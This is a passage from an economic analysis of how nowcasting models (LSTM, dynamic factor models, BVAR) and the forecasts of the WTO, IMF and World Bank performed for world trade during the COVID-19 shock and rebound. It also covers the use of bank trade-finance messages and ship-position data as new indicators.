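Hopp's first study, published in March 2021, tested the two methods on the calm period from the end of 2016 to the end of 2019. Hopp drew between 5 and 20 indicators at random from a pool of 116, fitted both models to them, and repeated this 100 times for each of three targets: the value of world goods exports, their volume, and the value of services exports. The LSTM had smaller average errors for every target and at almost every stage of the quarter. However, the test used simulated data vintages.

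The pandemic was a harder test. UNCTAD saved its data as they stood each month from March 2020 and each week from August. For *Performance of LSTM Neural Networks in Nowcasting during the COVID-19 Crisis*, Hopp estimated both models on data up to the end of 2019, then ran them on each saved vintage without changing their coefficients. Both models used the same indicators, 17 for each measure of goods exports and 21 for services, including factory output, export orders, retail sales and container traffic. For the LSTM, Hopp used average growth to fill in values that had not yet been published.

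The table gives average errors, in percentage points, across all estimates made within 100 days before or after the start of each quarter's last month. The outturns are growth rates from the previous quarter.

| Target and quarter | Outturn | MAE, DFM | MAE, LSTM | RMSE, DFM | RMSE, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Goods exports, value** | | | | | |
| Q2 2020 | −16.5% | 4.8 | 8.8 | 6.6 | 10.7 |
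| Q3 2020 | +21.6% | 12.8 | 11.7 | 16.2 | 12.3 |
| Q4 2020 | +7.1% | 6.5 | 1.6 | 6.9 | 1.8 |
| Q1 2021 | +6.7% | 3.5 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| Q2 2021 | +5.4% | 3.6 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| **Goods exports, volume** | | | | | |
| Q2 2020 | −13.2% | 6.7 | 6.6 | 7.9 | 8.3 |
| Q3 2020 | +16.1% | 9.3 | 13.1 | 10.4 | 13.2 |
| Q4 2020 | +3.8% | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Q1 2021 | +0.6% | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
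| Q2 2021 | +0.8% | 2.9 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| **Services exports** | | | | | |
| Q2 2020 | record fall | 9.1 | 13.0 | 11.2 | 14.2 |
| Q3 2020 | +5.3% | 5.5 | 1.1 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Q4 2020 | +10.8% | 7.7 | 7.7 | 8.7 | 7.8 |
| Q1 2021 | +3.8% | 3.6 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| Q2 2021 | +4.0% | 2.7 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

The LSTM had the smaller error in 10 of the 15 cases, by either measure.

In March and April 2020, the dynamic factor model (DFM) already showed the value of goods exports contracting in the second quarter, and its estimate dropped steeply in May and June. In July it implied a fall of about 24%, which was 7.6 points too large, because the figures for April and May had come out but few of the better June figures had. The estimate then rose by nearly 10 points and ended close to the actual figure in early September. UNCTAD also used a DFM for its published nowcasts, and its May estimate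 of a 26.9% fall had similarly been too large.

The LSTM's estimate did not drop sharply until June, too late to be of much use to a government that wanted a warning in April. By 22 June the WTO had published its own estimate of a steep fall in the second quarter. In July the LSTM's estimate was only 1.7 points below the actual figure, so it needed less correction.

The DFM's last estimate was that goods volumes fell about 8%, but they fell 13.2%. The LSTM's last estimate was closer. Both models had difficulty estimating the fall in services, which was almost twice as large as any since 2005.

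**The rebound.** Both models had larger errors for goods exports in the third quarter than in the second, but smaller errors for services. In June and July the DFM still predicted a steep third-quarter fall in goods exports, although trade had been growing since June. The DFM's factor depends partly on past values of the target, so the second-quarter collapse lowered its early third-quarter estimates. The LSTM's first estimate, 1.5% growth in value, was closer to the outcome. Both models' estimates rose most in August. The table shows the final estimates.

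| Final estimate | Outturn | DFM | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods value, Q3 2020 | +21.6% | +12.8% | +12.8% |
| Goods volume, Q3 2020 | +16.1% | +8.1% | +4.0% |
| Services, Q3 2020 | +5.3% | +7.1% | +5.0% |
| Goods value, Q4 2020 | +7.1% | +14.3% | +8.7% |
| Goods volume, Q4 2020 | +3.8% | +5.6% | +4.0% |
| Services, Q4 2020 | +10.8% | about 0 | +4.4% |
| Goods value, Q1 2021 | +6.7% | +1.6% | +6.7% |
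| Goods volume, Q1 2021 | +0.6% | +2.8% | +3.0% |
| Services, Q1 2021 | +3.8% | +5.3% | +3.9% |

The size of the nowcast errors for goods volumes in the third quarter depends on which figure for actual growth is right. Volumes grew by 16.1% in UNCTAD's series but by 11.6% in the WTO's. Against the WTO figure, the DFM's nowcast was 3.5 percentage points too low and the LSTM's was 7.6 points too low, compared with 8 and 12 points in Hopp's study.

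Even so, both models did worse than a simple calculation from CPB's data. By late September, CPB's figures showed July trade about 10% above its second-quarter average, so third-quarter growth would have been about 10% even if trade had then stopped growing. Neither model estimated growth that high, although Hopp kept updating them until December. Their indicators for goods volumes included CPB's monthly exports for emerging Asia and Japan but not its world total.

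After the rebound, from the fourth quarter of 2020, the LSTM was usually more accurate than the DFM, and its estimates moved around much less. For growth in the value of goods exports in the second quarter of 2021, the DFM's estimate started above 10%, fell to 1% by April, climbed to 13%, and settled at around 8% after two more swings. The LSTM's estimate began at about 1%, rose to 5% during May and ended at 5.8%, close to the actual 5.4%.

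Across the whole study, the DFM had the larger weekly revision 70% of the time, and the LSTM's revisions were on average a third as large. Hopp considers this gradual movement desirable in a volatile period, when an extreme reading may not last. But it comes partly from how Hopp filled the ragged edge. Most of the recent data are missing early in a quarter, so the LSTM's inputs are mostly average growth. When Hopp extended each series from its own past instead, the LSTM reacted faster, though still more gradually than the DFM.

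The study has no simple benchmark, but its models can be compared with a forecast of zero growth in every quarter. For goods volumes in the first two quarters of 2021, that forecast would have been off by 0.6 and 0.8 points, less than either model. In the third quarter of 2020, the LSTM's average error of 13.1 points was only 3 points smaller than the zero-growth forecast's error.

### CPB's forecast in autumn 2020

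In the autumn of 2020, CPB used its BVAR to extend its trade data, which then ended in July, by three months. Based on this extension, Peter van Bergeijk, Gerdien Meijerink and Bram Hendriks reported in a VoxEU column that world trade was already close to its pre-pandemic level and that the recovery would continue and strengthen over the third quarter. They also thought that the advanced economies could return to their pre-pandemic level within three months.

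Later data largely confirm this, with a delay. Trade was still 3% to 4% below its pre-pandemic level in August and passed it in November. Growth also slowed from month to month during the third quarter, although the model had suggested a stronger recovery. By June 2021 trade was about 5% above its pre-pandemic level, according to CPB's *World trade stabilizes* (2021).

The BVAR forecast was much more accurate than the WTO's October forecast, which appeared at about the same time and implied hardly any growth after July. The comparison slightly favors the BVAR, because a forecast that trade will be "close to" a level is easier to get right than an annual growth rate. But the BVAR forecast was broadly right about the autumn.

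The column also reported, from experience, that the BVAR was better than machine learning in periods of large and fast change. The machine learning techniques it named were the lasso (a regression that drops most of its variables), the random forest (which averages many decision trees) and support vector regression. It attributed the difference to machine learning's reliance on past patterns, which do not include a sudden break, and to the BVAR's greater sensitivity to recent changes. It qualified this by stressing the words "somewhat" and "relatively".

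### CPB's own test of machine learning

Hendriks also worked on CPB's Discussion Paper 441, in which Dubovik and colleagues formally tested the claim. They compared the BVAR with the lasso, the random forest and a simple average of all three. They ran the machine-learning methods first on the BVAR's 23 series and then on 11,017 series from a commercial database. For every month from April 2006 to September 2019, they forecast world trade one, two, three and six months ahead.

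The table shows the results two months ahead, the horizon that matches the delay in CPB's data. The BVAR row gives the RMSE in percentage points, and the other rows give each method's RMSE as a multiple of the BVAR's.

| Method | Financial crisis, August 2008 to August 2009 | All other months |
|---|---|---|
| BVAR | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Lasso, 23 series | 1.34 | 1.00 |
| Random forest, 23 series | 1.42 | 0.98 |
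| Lasso, 11,017 series | 1.45 | 0.99 |
| Random forest, 11,017 series | 1.65 | 1.00 |
| Average with BVAR, 23 series | 1.22 | 0.94 |
| Average with BVAR, 11,017 series | 1.29 | 0.91 |

During the financial crisis, the BVAR outperformed the lasso and the random forest by a third or more, in line with the VoxEU column. In ordinary months the methods performed about equally well. However, Dubovik and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the methods in either period.

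Their reason is that the crisis lasted only 13 months and they ran 24 comparisons. With that many tests, a few will look significant by chance, so they applied a correction that requires much stronger evidence for each one. The strongest result needed a probability of about 0.2% or less of arising by luck, instead of the usual 5%, and none of the 24 passed.

This is consistent with the claim about fast change. The differences during the crisis were large and almost all favoured the BVAR, but one crisis provides too little data to rule out luck. The test also ended before the pandemic and used a single vintage of revised data, so it can't show how the methods would have performed on the first estimates of 2020.

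The larger dataset made the machine-learning methods less accurate during the crisis. Dubovik and colleagues think the likely cause is overfitting, since 344 months of data were too few to separate the useful series from thousands that matched only by chance.

### Nowcasting services trade

Services trade is harder to nowcast because fewer timely data are available, and its fall in 2020 was unprecedented. OECD economists Jaax, Gonzales and Mourougane built models for the monthly services trade of the G7 countries. In an early version of *Nowcasting aggregate services trade*, which gives results only for the United States, they started with 98 candidate variables, such as unemployment, share prices, goods trade, uncertainty indices and Google searches for hotels or air travel. After regressions and the lasso had removed most of these, the best model for exports had 13 variables and the best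 for imports had nine.

The models were fitted to data up to June 2017 and tested up to July 2020. The average of the five best models captured only about 36% of the fall in American services trade during the pandemic, for both exports and imports.

The finished version covers all seven countries and combines machine learning with dynamic factor models. According to the abstract of *Nowcasting aggregate services trade*, the models captured about 67% of the fall in exports and 60% of the fall in imports, on average across the G7. Their errors one month ahead were 30% to 35% smaller than those of a simple benchmark. No single model was best, and a weighted average of the good models looked most promising. The improvement from 36% may partly reflect the choice of countries, since the early figure covers only the United States.

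In the spring of 2020, a government using a nowcast that captured two-thirds of the collapse in trade would have known that the fall was extraordinary, but would have underestimated it by a third. Hopp's two models likewise underestimated the fall in world services exports.

### What five quarters can show

The LSTM's ten wins out of 15 could easily be luck. If the LSTM and the DFM were equally good and the 15 cases were independent, the LSTM would win ten or more of them about 15% of the time. But the cases are far from independent, because the value and volume of goods exports measure the same shipments, and all 15 cases come from a single shock and its aftermath.

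Averaged over all 15 cases, the MAE was 5.1 points for the LSTM and 5.4 for the DFM, a difference of about 7%. The DFM was better in the second and third quarters of 2020, when users most needed help, averaging 8.0 points against the LSTM's 9.1. The LSTM's overall advantage came from the next three quarters, when it averaged 2.4 points against the DFM's 3.7. For goods volumes, the measure that the WTO forecasts, the DFM had the smaller average error over the five quarters.

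Hopp reported that the LSTM's lead was statistically significant in six cases by MAE and seven by RMSE. These tests treat each week's estimate as separate evidence, but one week's error for a quarter is mostly the same as the previous week's. The tests also checked only whether the LSTM was better, so they could not detect the DFM's clear lead for goods volumes in the third quarter of 2020.

The study gives firmer evidence about how the models behave. The LSTM's average revision was smaller in all 15 cases because of how the two models work. Someone who has to explain each week's change to a minister therefore has reason to prefer the LSTM, though the DFM may be the better choice for someone who wants early warning and can tolerate false alarms.

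Hopp (2022), in *Benchmarking Econometric and Machine Learning Methodologies in Nowcasting*, tested 12 methods on US GDP growth, rather than trade, in three turbulent periods. The table shows each method's average RMSE as a share of the RMSE of a simple equation that predicts GDP growth from its own past values.

| Method | 1972–1983 | 2005–2010 | 2016–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BVAR | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
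| LSTM | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| DFM | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.51 |

The BVAR and the LSTM were the best overall and were the only methods that captured both the collapse and the rebound of 2020 well. The ranking changed between periods, with the DFM falling from second in the first to sixth in the other two. The BVAR had the largest revisions in the two later periods. It also had a small advantage, because Hopp re-estimated it as new data arrived but kept the LSTM and the DFM fixed. In the calm years before 2020, the simple equation beat all the other methods.

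The specification of a model can matter more than the choice of method. Hopp's trade study used a DFM with a single common factor. In the GDP study, a DFM of that kind did significantly worse than one with separate factors for different parts of the economy. Jackson and Rivera Greenwood found something similar for world trade, using a model with two global factors and one each for the United States, China, Asia and Europe. In a simulation of 2020, this model lowered its trade forecast earlier than a single-factor model because it gave more weight to China's slump early in the year. It also picked up the recovery in China's trade from the spring, while the single-factor model gave too much weight to weak European data.

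At the start of a quarter, their regional model's RMSE for 2020–22 was about 40% smaller than the single-factor model's. With only 12 quarters to compare, the difference was not statistically significant, and the economists built the regional model years later, knowing that the pandemic had hit regions at different times. The gap is still several times the 7% that separated the LSTM from the DFM in Hopp's study.

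## 2021: forecasts of the rebound

Nowcasts cover only about the next quarter, so companies and governments planning for the whole of 2021 had to rely on annual forecasts. Between April 2020 and October 2021, the WTO published five figures for growth in goods trade in 2021, ranging from 7.2% to 24%. Goods trade actually grew by 9.8%.

### How the forecast moved

The highest forecasts for 2021 were the earliest, with trade rebounding by 21.3% and 24% in the WTO's two scenarios of April 2020. In June it suggested that growth might be around 5% if the recovery was weak, or around 20% if trade quickly returned to its earlier path.

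In October 2020 the WTO forecast that world trade would grow 7.2% in 2021, which it considered closer to the weak recovery scenario, according to the release in EUROMETAL. It estimated that new lockdowns could take up to 4 percentage points off trade growth in 2021 and that rapid deployment of an effective vaccine could add up to 3, as reported in Free Malaysia Today's *WTO says global trade crunch will be less severe than forecast* (2020).

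Several vaccines were in use by 31 March 2021, but the WTO raised its forecast for trade growth in 2021 only to 8.0%. According to Raja, faster vaccine production would add about 2.5 percentage points to growth, while slow production or resistant variants would subtract nearly 2. The WTO again said the risks were firmly on the downside.

In October 2021 the WTO forecast that the volume of world merchandise trade would grow by 10.8% that year. According to its release, reprinted in Marex Media's *WTO forecasts global merchandise trade volume growth*, trade in the second quarter was 22% higher than a year earlier. To reach the forecast, trade had to grow by only 0.8% a quarter for the rest of the year.

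In April 2022 the WTO reported growth of 9.8% for 2021, according to the release published by 3News. The table uses this figure and the 5.0% fall for 2020 that the WTO reported at the same time. The last two columns convert each pair of growth rates into a level, with trade in 2019 set at 100.

| WTO forecast | 2020 | 2021 | Error for 2021 growth | Level in 2021 | Error for level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
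| April 2020, optimistic | −12.9% | +21.3% | −11.5 | 105.7 | −1.4 |
| April 2020, pessimistic | −31.9% | +24.0% | −14.2 | 84.4 | +19.9 |
| October 2020 | −9.2% | +7.2% | +2.6 | 97.3 | +7.0 |
| March 2021 | −5.3% | +8.0% | +1.8 | 102.3 | +2.0 |
| October 2021 | −5.3% | +10.8% | −1.0 | 104.9 | −0.6 |
| Outturn, April 2022 | −5.0% | +9.8% | | 104.3 | |

Later revisions make little difference. The WTO's *World Trade Statistical Review 2022* gives a fall of 5.2% in 2020 and a rise of 9.7% in 2021, which puts the 2021 level at 104.0 (2019 = 100).

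The March 2021 error of 1.8 points equalled the WTO's average April error from 2010 to 2017, a good result so soon after a historic slump. The October 2021 error was about three times the usual October error, but a quarter of the October 2020 error.

### Growth rates and levels

The optimistic scenario was much less accurate than the October 2020 forecast on growth rates. It missed by 7.9 points in 2020 and 11.5 in 2021, compared with 4.2 and 2.6 for the October forecast. It was more accurate on the level of trade in 2021, missing by 1.4 points, compared with 7 for the October forecast.

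The level depends on both growth rates:

level in 2021 = 100 × (1 + growth in 2020) × (1 + growth in 2021)

An error in one year can therefore cancel or add to an error in the other. In 2020 trade was 9.1% higher than in the optimistic scenario, but it then grew more slowly than the scenario assumed and was 1.3% below it in 2021. Trade was 4.6% higher than the October 2020 forecast in 2020, then grew faster than forecast and was 7.2% higher in 2021.

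Some of this cancelling follows from the WTO's equations. Where imports and GDP were cointegrated, the equation tied the level of imports to the level of GDP, so an exaggerated fall led to an exaggerated rebound. The invented coefficients used earlier to illustrate the ADL equation had an immediate elasticity of 3 and a long-run elasticity of 1.4. With these, if GDP falls by 1% and recovers fully the next year, imports are forecast to be 3% below their starting level in the first year and 0.8% above it in the second. If the true immediate elasticity is 1.2 and the other assumptions are unchanged, imports are actually 1.2% below their starting level in the first year and 0.1% below it in the second. The forecast of import growth is then 1.8 points too low in the first year and about 2.7 points too high in the second, but the forecast level in the second year is only 0.9 points too high.

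The smaller slump also reduced the growth needed for a full recovery. If trade would have grown by 2.5% a year without the pandemic, a full recovery meant rising from its 2020 level to about 105 in 2021 (2019 = 100).

| Fall in 2020 | Growth needed in 2021 to return to trend |
|---|---|
| 12.9% (April 2020, optimistic) | 20.6% |
| 9.2% (October 2020) | 15.7% |
| 5.0% (outturn) | 10.6% |

The WTO's October 2020 release still compared its new forecast with growth of about 20% for a return to trend, although by then about 16% would have been enough. Actual growth of 9.8% was closer to the WTO's figure for a weak recovery, but it brought trade to within about 1% of the trend.

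A good score on the level is only modest evidence of skill. Ignoring the pandemic and extending the 2019 figure by 2.5% a year would have given a forecast for 2021 that was off by less than 1 point, closer than the optimistic scenario. The scenario got the level about right because it assumed that trade would return close to its trend. That assumption took judgement, since the WTO had reason to doubt it: trade never returned to its earlier trend after the financial crisis, as the WTO's economists pointed out on VoxEU in April 2020.

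The WTO's October 2020 forecast assumed a more lasting loss of trade than occurred, partly because it underestimated GDP. It implied that world GDP in 2021 would be about the same as in 2019, but according to the 2022 review, GDP was 2.2% higher. With the long-run elasticity of 1.4, that difference accounts for about 3 of the 7 percentage points of error in the trade forecast. The rest came from the assumed link between GDP and trade, since the WTO expected trade to remain 2.7% below its 2019 level even with GDP fully recovered.

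The optimistic scenario also contained regional errors, although its world total was accurate. It implied that Asia's exports would be 8.0% higher in 2021 than in 2019, but by October 2021 the WTO expected them to be 14.7% higher. For Europe, the scenario implied a rise of 5.8%, and the WTO expected 1.0%. For North America, it implied a rise of 2.5%, and the WTO expected a fall of 0.6%. In both years, the scenario would have misled anyone planning container services from Asia.

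The right measure depends on the decision. A port authority deciding whether to enlarge a terminal needs to know the level of trade, meaning how much cargo will arrive in 2021 or 2022. A shipping line deciding how many ships to idle in the summer of 2020 needs to know the change in that year, which the optimistic scenario got badly wrong. Growth rates also suit questions about the current pace of the economy, but the growth rate for the year after a crash means little without the size of the crash. For this reason, the WTO argued in its October 2021 release that cumulative growth since 2019 showed the pandemic's effect on trade better than annual growth.

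Ranges have the same problem. The October 2020 risks implied growth of between 3.2% and 10.2% in 2021, which included the outturn of 9.8%, but even the top of that range would have left trade at 100.1, more than 4 points too low. The March 2021 range included both the actual growth and the actual level, as its upper end implied growth of 10.5% and a level of 104.6.

### The IMF and the World Bank

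The IMF and World Bank forecasts include services, so they should be compared with the outturn for total trade. The IMF's April 2022 outlook estimated that total trade fell 7.9% in 2020 and grew 10.1% in 2021. The 2020 fall is about one percentage point smaller than in the estimate that combines the WTO's goods volumes with its dollar figures for services.

| Forecast | 2020 | 2021 | Error for 2021 growth | Level in 2021 | Error for level |
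|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF, April 2020 | −11.0% | +8.4% | +1.7 | 96.5 | +4.9 |
| IMF, June 2020 | −11.9% | +8.0% | +2.1 | 95.1 | +6.3 |
| World Bank, June 2020 | −13.4% | +5.3% | +4.8 | 91.2 | +10.2 |
| IMF, April 2021 | −8.5% | +8.4% | +1.7 | 99.2 | +2.2 |
| Outturn, IMF, April 2022 | −7.9% | +10.1% | | 101.4 | |

The IMF forecast growth of 8.4% for 2021 in both April 2020 and April 2021. The second forecast implied a level of trade almost 3 points higher, because the IMF had by then reduced its estimate of the 2020 fall. The IMF and the World Bank were too pessimistic about both years, so their errors accumulated, as they did in the WTO's October 2020 forecast. The World Bank's June 2020 forecast had the largest error on the level of trade, apart from the WTO's pessimistic scenario.

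Services account for part of the difference between 101.4 for total trade and 104.3 for goods. The IMF's *Divergent Recoveries amid High Uncertainty* (2021) reported that goods trade had already returned to its pre-pandemic level by the spring, while services trade was still weak. In dollar terms, services trade in 2021 was still 5% below 2019, according to the WTO's 2022 review, and spending on travel was 57% below. Digitally delivered services, which include finance and computing, were 30% above their 2019 value.

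### Vaccines, American spending and goods

Two later developments explain much of the October 2020 forecast's error for 2021. Companies announced effective vaccines in November 2020, and the United States adopted a further $1.9 trillion of fiscal support in March 2021. The IMF expected that package to boost American growth strongly and to help the country's trading partners.

They explain less of the error in the March 2021 forecast, because the WTO already knew about both. It expected North American imports to grow by 11.4% and attributed this to American government spending. In October it raised that figure only to 12.6%. It raised its forecasts of import growth more for South and Central America, from around 8% to 19.9%, and for Asia, from below 8% to 10.7%. Asia accounts for much more trade than South and Central America, so it probably contributed more to the increase in the world forecast.

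Vaccination went faster than the March forecast assumed. By October, countries had administered more than 6 billion doses, though only 2.2% of people in low-income countries had received at least one. The WTO said trade was following a path close to its upside scenario. That scenario had also added 1 percentage point to world GDP growth, whereas the WTO's GDP forecast had risen by only 0.2 percentage points, to 5.3%. The higher trade forecast therefore depended mostly on trade responding more strongly to GDP. GDP growth for the year turned out to be 5.8%, so part of the extra trade reflected a stronger economy.

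Goods trade also gained because people were still buying goods in place of some travel and entertainment. According to the IMF, the recovery in demand came mainly from products for working from home and delayed purchases of durable goods, especially cars. The WTO's review attributed the faster recovery of goods trade to consumer demand in the advanced economies, supported by government stimulus.

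### Ports, containers and chips

The transport system could not expand quickly to meet this demand. Ports were handling containers at or near record levels, but total traffic had been mostly flat since October 2020, according to the WTO's review. An index of container freight rates from Shanghai rose more than fourfold over the year to autumn 2021. Surveys of purchasing managers showed delivery times lengthening sharply.

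The review attributes the problem, often described as a container shortage, to a misallocation of containers rather than a worldwide shortage. Strong demand for goods and pandemic restrictions congested ports, which delayed ships and left containers in the wrong places.

A shortage of semiconductors held back car production. Trade in cars and car parts dropped unusually sharply in June 2021, while trade in chips did not. The WTO suggested that chipmakers had diverted supplies to consumer electronics during the pandemic, leaving too few for carmakers when they increased production again. In 2021, the dollar value of trade in automotive products was 4% lower than in 2019, although the value of all goods trade was 17% higher.

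In its October 2021 forecast, the WTO acknowledged these problems but judged them unlikely to affect world totals much. It expected year-on-year trade growth of 10.9% in the third quarter and 6.6% in the fourth. The review later put growth at 7.8% and 6.1%. Averaged over the four quarters of the year, these two errors come to about 0.9 percentage points, nearly all of the error in the annual forecast.

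Most of the error was in the third quarter, which had ended four days before the WTO published its forecast, when the monthly data were still incomplete. CPB (2021) later reported that trade fell by 1.1% in September and was 1.1% lower in the third quarter than in the second. Trade then rose by 1.6% in October.

The share of the shortfall caused by bottlenecks is hard to determine. The WTO said in April 2022 that growth might have been stronger without repeated waves of COVID-19, and UNCTAD pointed to unexpectedly slow growth in China in the third quarter. These causes overlap, since infections also closed factories and ports. New export orders had been weakening since May, which suggests that demand was cooling too. Even if bottlenecks explain the entire error, they lowered annual growth by only about 1 percentage point relative to the October forecast. They could have reduced trade more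 relative to what buyers wanted, but the forecast errors cannot measure that.

### Prices and forecasts in dollars

Bottlenecks held back volumes and raised prices, so the value of trade grew much faster than its volume. In 2021 the dollar value of goods trade rose by 26% and the volume by 9.8%, which implies that prices rose by about 15%. Compared with 2019, volume was about 4% higher and value 17% higher.

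Fuel accounted for much of the difference. World fuel exports rose by 64% in value as fuel prices rose by 73%. Exports from regions that sell a lot of fuel therefore grew rapidly in value but little in volume, as the WTO's review shows. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Goods trade in 2021 | Value | Volume | Implied prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | +26.1% | +9.7% | +15% |
| Asia | +28.7% | +12.3% | +15% |
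| North America | +23.2% | +9.5% | +13% |
| Europe | +22.5% | +8.2% | +13% |
| Middle East | +31.2% | +4.9% | +25% |
| Russia and neighbouring states | +34.2% | +4.8% | +28% |

A forecast in dollars therefore had to predict prices as well as quantities. In the spring of 2021, UNCTAD forecast that the value of trade would rise by about 16% that year, with 19% for goods and 8% for services. In November it raised the total to about 23%. UNCTAD's *Global trade hits record high of $28.5 trillion in 2021* later reported actual growth of 25%, so the two forecasts were too low by about 9 and 2 percentage points.

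Larger price rises than expected probably caused most of the spring error. UNCTAD did not publish a separate volume forecast, but if it had expected the same 8% growth in goods volume as the WTO, its forecast of 19% growth in the value of goods trade would have implied a 10% rise in prices. Actual volume growth was less than 2 points above that 8%, while price growth was about 5 points above the implied 10%.

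Higher freight rates also inflated the value of trade in services. Trade in transport services rose by 35% in value in 2021, and sea transport's share of it increased from 42% in 2019 to 50%. Container traffic had hardly grown since the previous autumn, so these increases were not a sign that ships were carrying far more cargo.

Rapid price changes make volume figures less certain too, because statisticians often calculate volume by dividing value by a price index. With value up 26.1%, a price rise of 15% implies volume growth of 9.7%, and a price rise of 16% implies 8.7%. A one-point error in measuring prices would therefore change measured volume growth by as much as the error in the WTO's October 2021 forecast.

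## New data and revised models after the first shock

In mid-April 2020, official figures for world trade were available only up to January. Economists at the IMF and at the Kiel Institute, a German economic research centre, looked to bank messages and ship movements for more timely signs of trade. Others kept the usual indicators and changed the models that turn them into estimates.

### Letters of credit

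An exporter that does not know a foreign customer may want a guarantee of payment before it ships. With a *letter of credit*, the importer's bank promises to pay once it receives documents showing that the exporter has shipped the goods. The bank sends this promise to the exporter's bank through SWIFT, a messaging network that links more than 11,000 financial institutions. The exporter then produces and ships the goods, so the message usually goes out weeks before customs officers record the trade.

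Carton, Hu and colleagues (2020) used SWIFT messages about letters of credit at the IMF in *Improving the Short-term Forecast of World Trade During the Covid-19 Pandemic*. SWIFT gives the IMF anonymous monthly totals for each pair of countries a few working days after the month ends. These totals covered only about 15% of world trade in 2019. Companies use letters of credit mainly with new customers and in places where contracts are hard to enforce, and most often in Asia.

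The economists estimated this equation:

Δwₜ = α + Σβᵢ Δwₜ₋ᵢ + Σγⱼ Δsₜ₋ⱼ + Σδⱼ Δoₜ₋ⱼ + Σθⱼ pₜ₋ⱼ + εₜ

Here w is the value of world trade in dollars, s is the value of letters of credit and o is the oil price, all in logarithms. The index p measures manufacturers' new export orders. Each sum covers four past months, and all except the first also include the current month. A fall in the oil price directly lowers w because w is a dollar value.

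Letters of credit added little once oil prices and export orders were in the equation. Past trade alone explained 3% of the variation in trade growth, after a correction for the number of variables, and adding letters of credit raised this to 26%. But oil prices and export orders explained 73% without the letters, and the full equation explained 75%. Oil prices and export orders are also available at least as early as the data on letters of credit.

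From June 2019 to May 2020, the equation's RMSE for world trade one month ahead was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.4 for a forecast that trade always grows at its average rate. The difference was not statistically significant, because the test covered only 12 months. Constant growth is also an easy forecast to beat in a period that includes April 2020. Carton and colleagues also compared their forecasts with ones based on shipping prices and on trade's own past, but not with one based on oil prices and export orders alone, so it is unclear how much the letters of credit contributed to the accuracy.

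The forecast of 16 April 2020 used bank messages up to March. It predicted a substantial fall in trade and was close to the actual figures for February and March, but the collapse in April was much deeper than predicted. A forecast from the Baltic Dry Index, which tracks the cost of shipping bulk cargo such as ore and grain, was more accurate one or two months ahead and less accurate after that. In August the equation predicted a moderate recovery, but the actual recovery was stronger.

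The messages helped to explain the trade of Turkey, South Korea, China and several other Asian economies. They were of little use for Japan, Britain and the United States, where large banks also handle letters of credit for trade between other countries.

### Documentary collections

A year later, *Another Piece of the Puzzle* (Ghazaryan, Goumilevski and colleagues, 2021) added a cheaper kind of trade finance, the *documentary collection*. The exporter ships the goods and sends the ownership documents through its bank to the importer's bank, which releases them only when the importer pays or agrees to pay on a set date. Neither bank guarantees payment, so the method suits companies that already know each other. Documentary collections financed just over 1% of world trade in 2020.

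Despite this tiny share, collections moved closely with world trade. Together with letters of credit, they raised the explained variation from 7% to 44% in data up to June 2021. Once oil prices and export orders were in the equation, the bank messages added only 0.3 percentage points, for a total of 75.3%. In a standard joint test of the ten bank-message terms, based on the likelihoods the economists published, an improvement this large would occur about one time in five even if the messages contained no extra information.

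Collections in the current month stayed statistically significant in the full equation, but letters of credit did not. The economists suggest that letters of credit finance much of Asia's oil and gas trade, so they overlap with the oil price.

In 2020, the equation's average error one month ahead was 4.2 points, against 4.5 for a dynamic factor model of 28 series. Averaged over one to six months ahead, the error was 5.8 points for the equation and 5.6 for the factor model. The equation, with a handful of well-chosen indicators, therefore did about as well as the much larger model. The factor model showed a decline as early as February, but it badly underestimated the recovery from May to August.

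### Ship positions

Large ships broadcast their identity, position, speed, course and draught (how deep they sit in the water) by radio to avoid collisions. Satellites and coastal stations pick up these signals, so anyone who buys the data can track their movements with a delay of only hours. Container ships carry almost half of world trade by value.

*Thinking Outside the Container* (Stamer 2022) describes two earlier studies in which IMF economists tried these signals. The first, in 2019, estimated cargo flows at two Maltese ports and compared them with Malta's official trade data. The second, a 2020 proof of concept by a team under Diego Cerdeiro, estimated ships' cargo in metric tons and showed that the totals for a country's ports tend to move with its imports and exports. Cheap bulk goods dominate these totals, as they do in any measure by weight. The series also starts only in 2015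 and is published with a lag of about a month.

Stamer, an economist at the Kiel Institute, used ship signals to estimate the growth of trade itself. The first task was to estimate how full each container ship was:

load = capacity × (draught − empty draught) / (full draught − empty draught)

A container ship's load can be estimated from how deep it sits in the water. In an invented example, a ship with room for 10,000 containers that sits 8 metres deep when empty and 16 when full would be carrying about 7,500 at a depth of 14 metres. Stamer added up these loads by month for ships entering and leaving each port, merging small ports with larger neighbours. For the open sea, Stamer divided the map into squares of 10 degrees and separated the ships in the 100 busiest squares by direction. This gave about 880 monthly series.

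There were far too many series for fewer than 100 months of trade data. For each country, Stamer used the lasso to pick 35 to 45 of them, then combined these into a few factors, usually no more than three, that moved most closely with the country's trade. The model can therefore use any port whose data have moved with a country's trade in the past, including foreign ports. It worked well for landlocked Austria by using ports in Germany and Italy.

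The table shows the errors in forecasting the current month's growth in trade volume. The last two columns give the ratio of these errors to those of two simpler forecasts, one that predicts average growth every month and one from an equation with past trade and other leading indicators.

| | Error (percentage points) | Relative to average growth | Relative to indicator equation |
|---|---|---|---|
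| World imports | 1.2 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| World exports | 1.8 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| US imports | 1.4 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| US exports | 3.4 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| EU imports | 2.1 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| EU exports | 2.7 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Chinese imports | 2.4 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Chinese exports | 3.9 | 0.76 | 0.53 |

In the first half of 2020, the ship model's error averaged about half that of an equation using only past trade. In the two years before, its error ranged from about 0.5 to 1.25 times the equation's, depending on the country, and the equation was more accurate for several countries. The ship model's result in the crisis is less impressive than it looks, because an equation based only on past trade cannot anticipate a lockdown.

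The indicator equation was also weak, often doing worse than average growth, partly because it was estimated on few years of data. When Stamer extended the equation's data back to 2007 for Germany and the United States, the ship model's relative error roughly doubled but stayed below 1.

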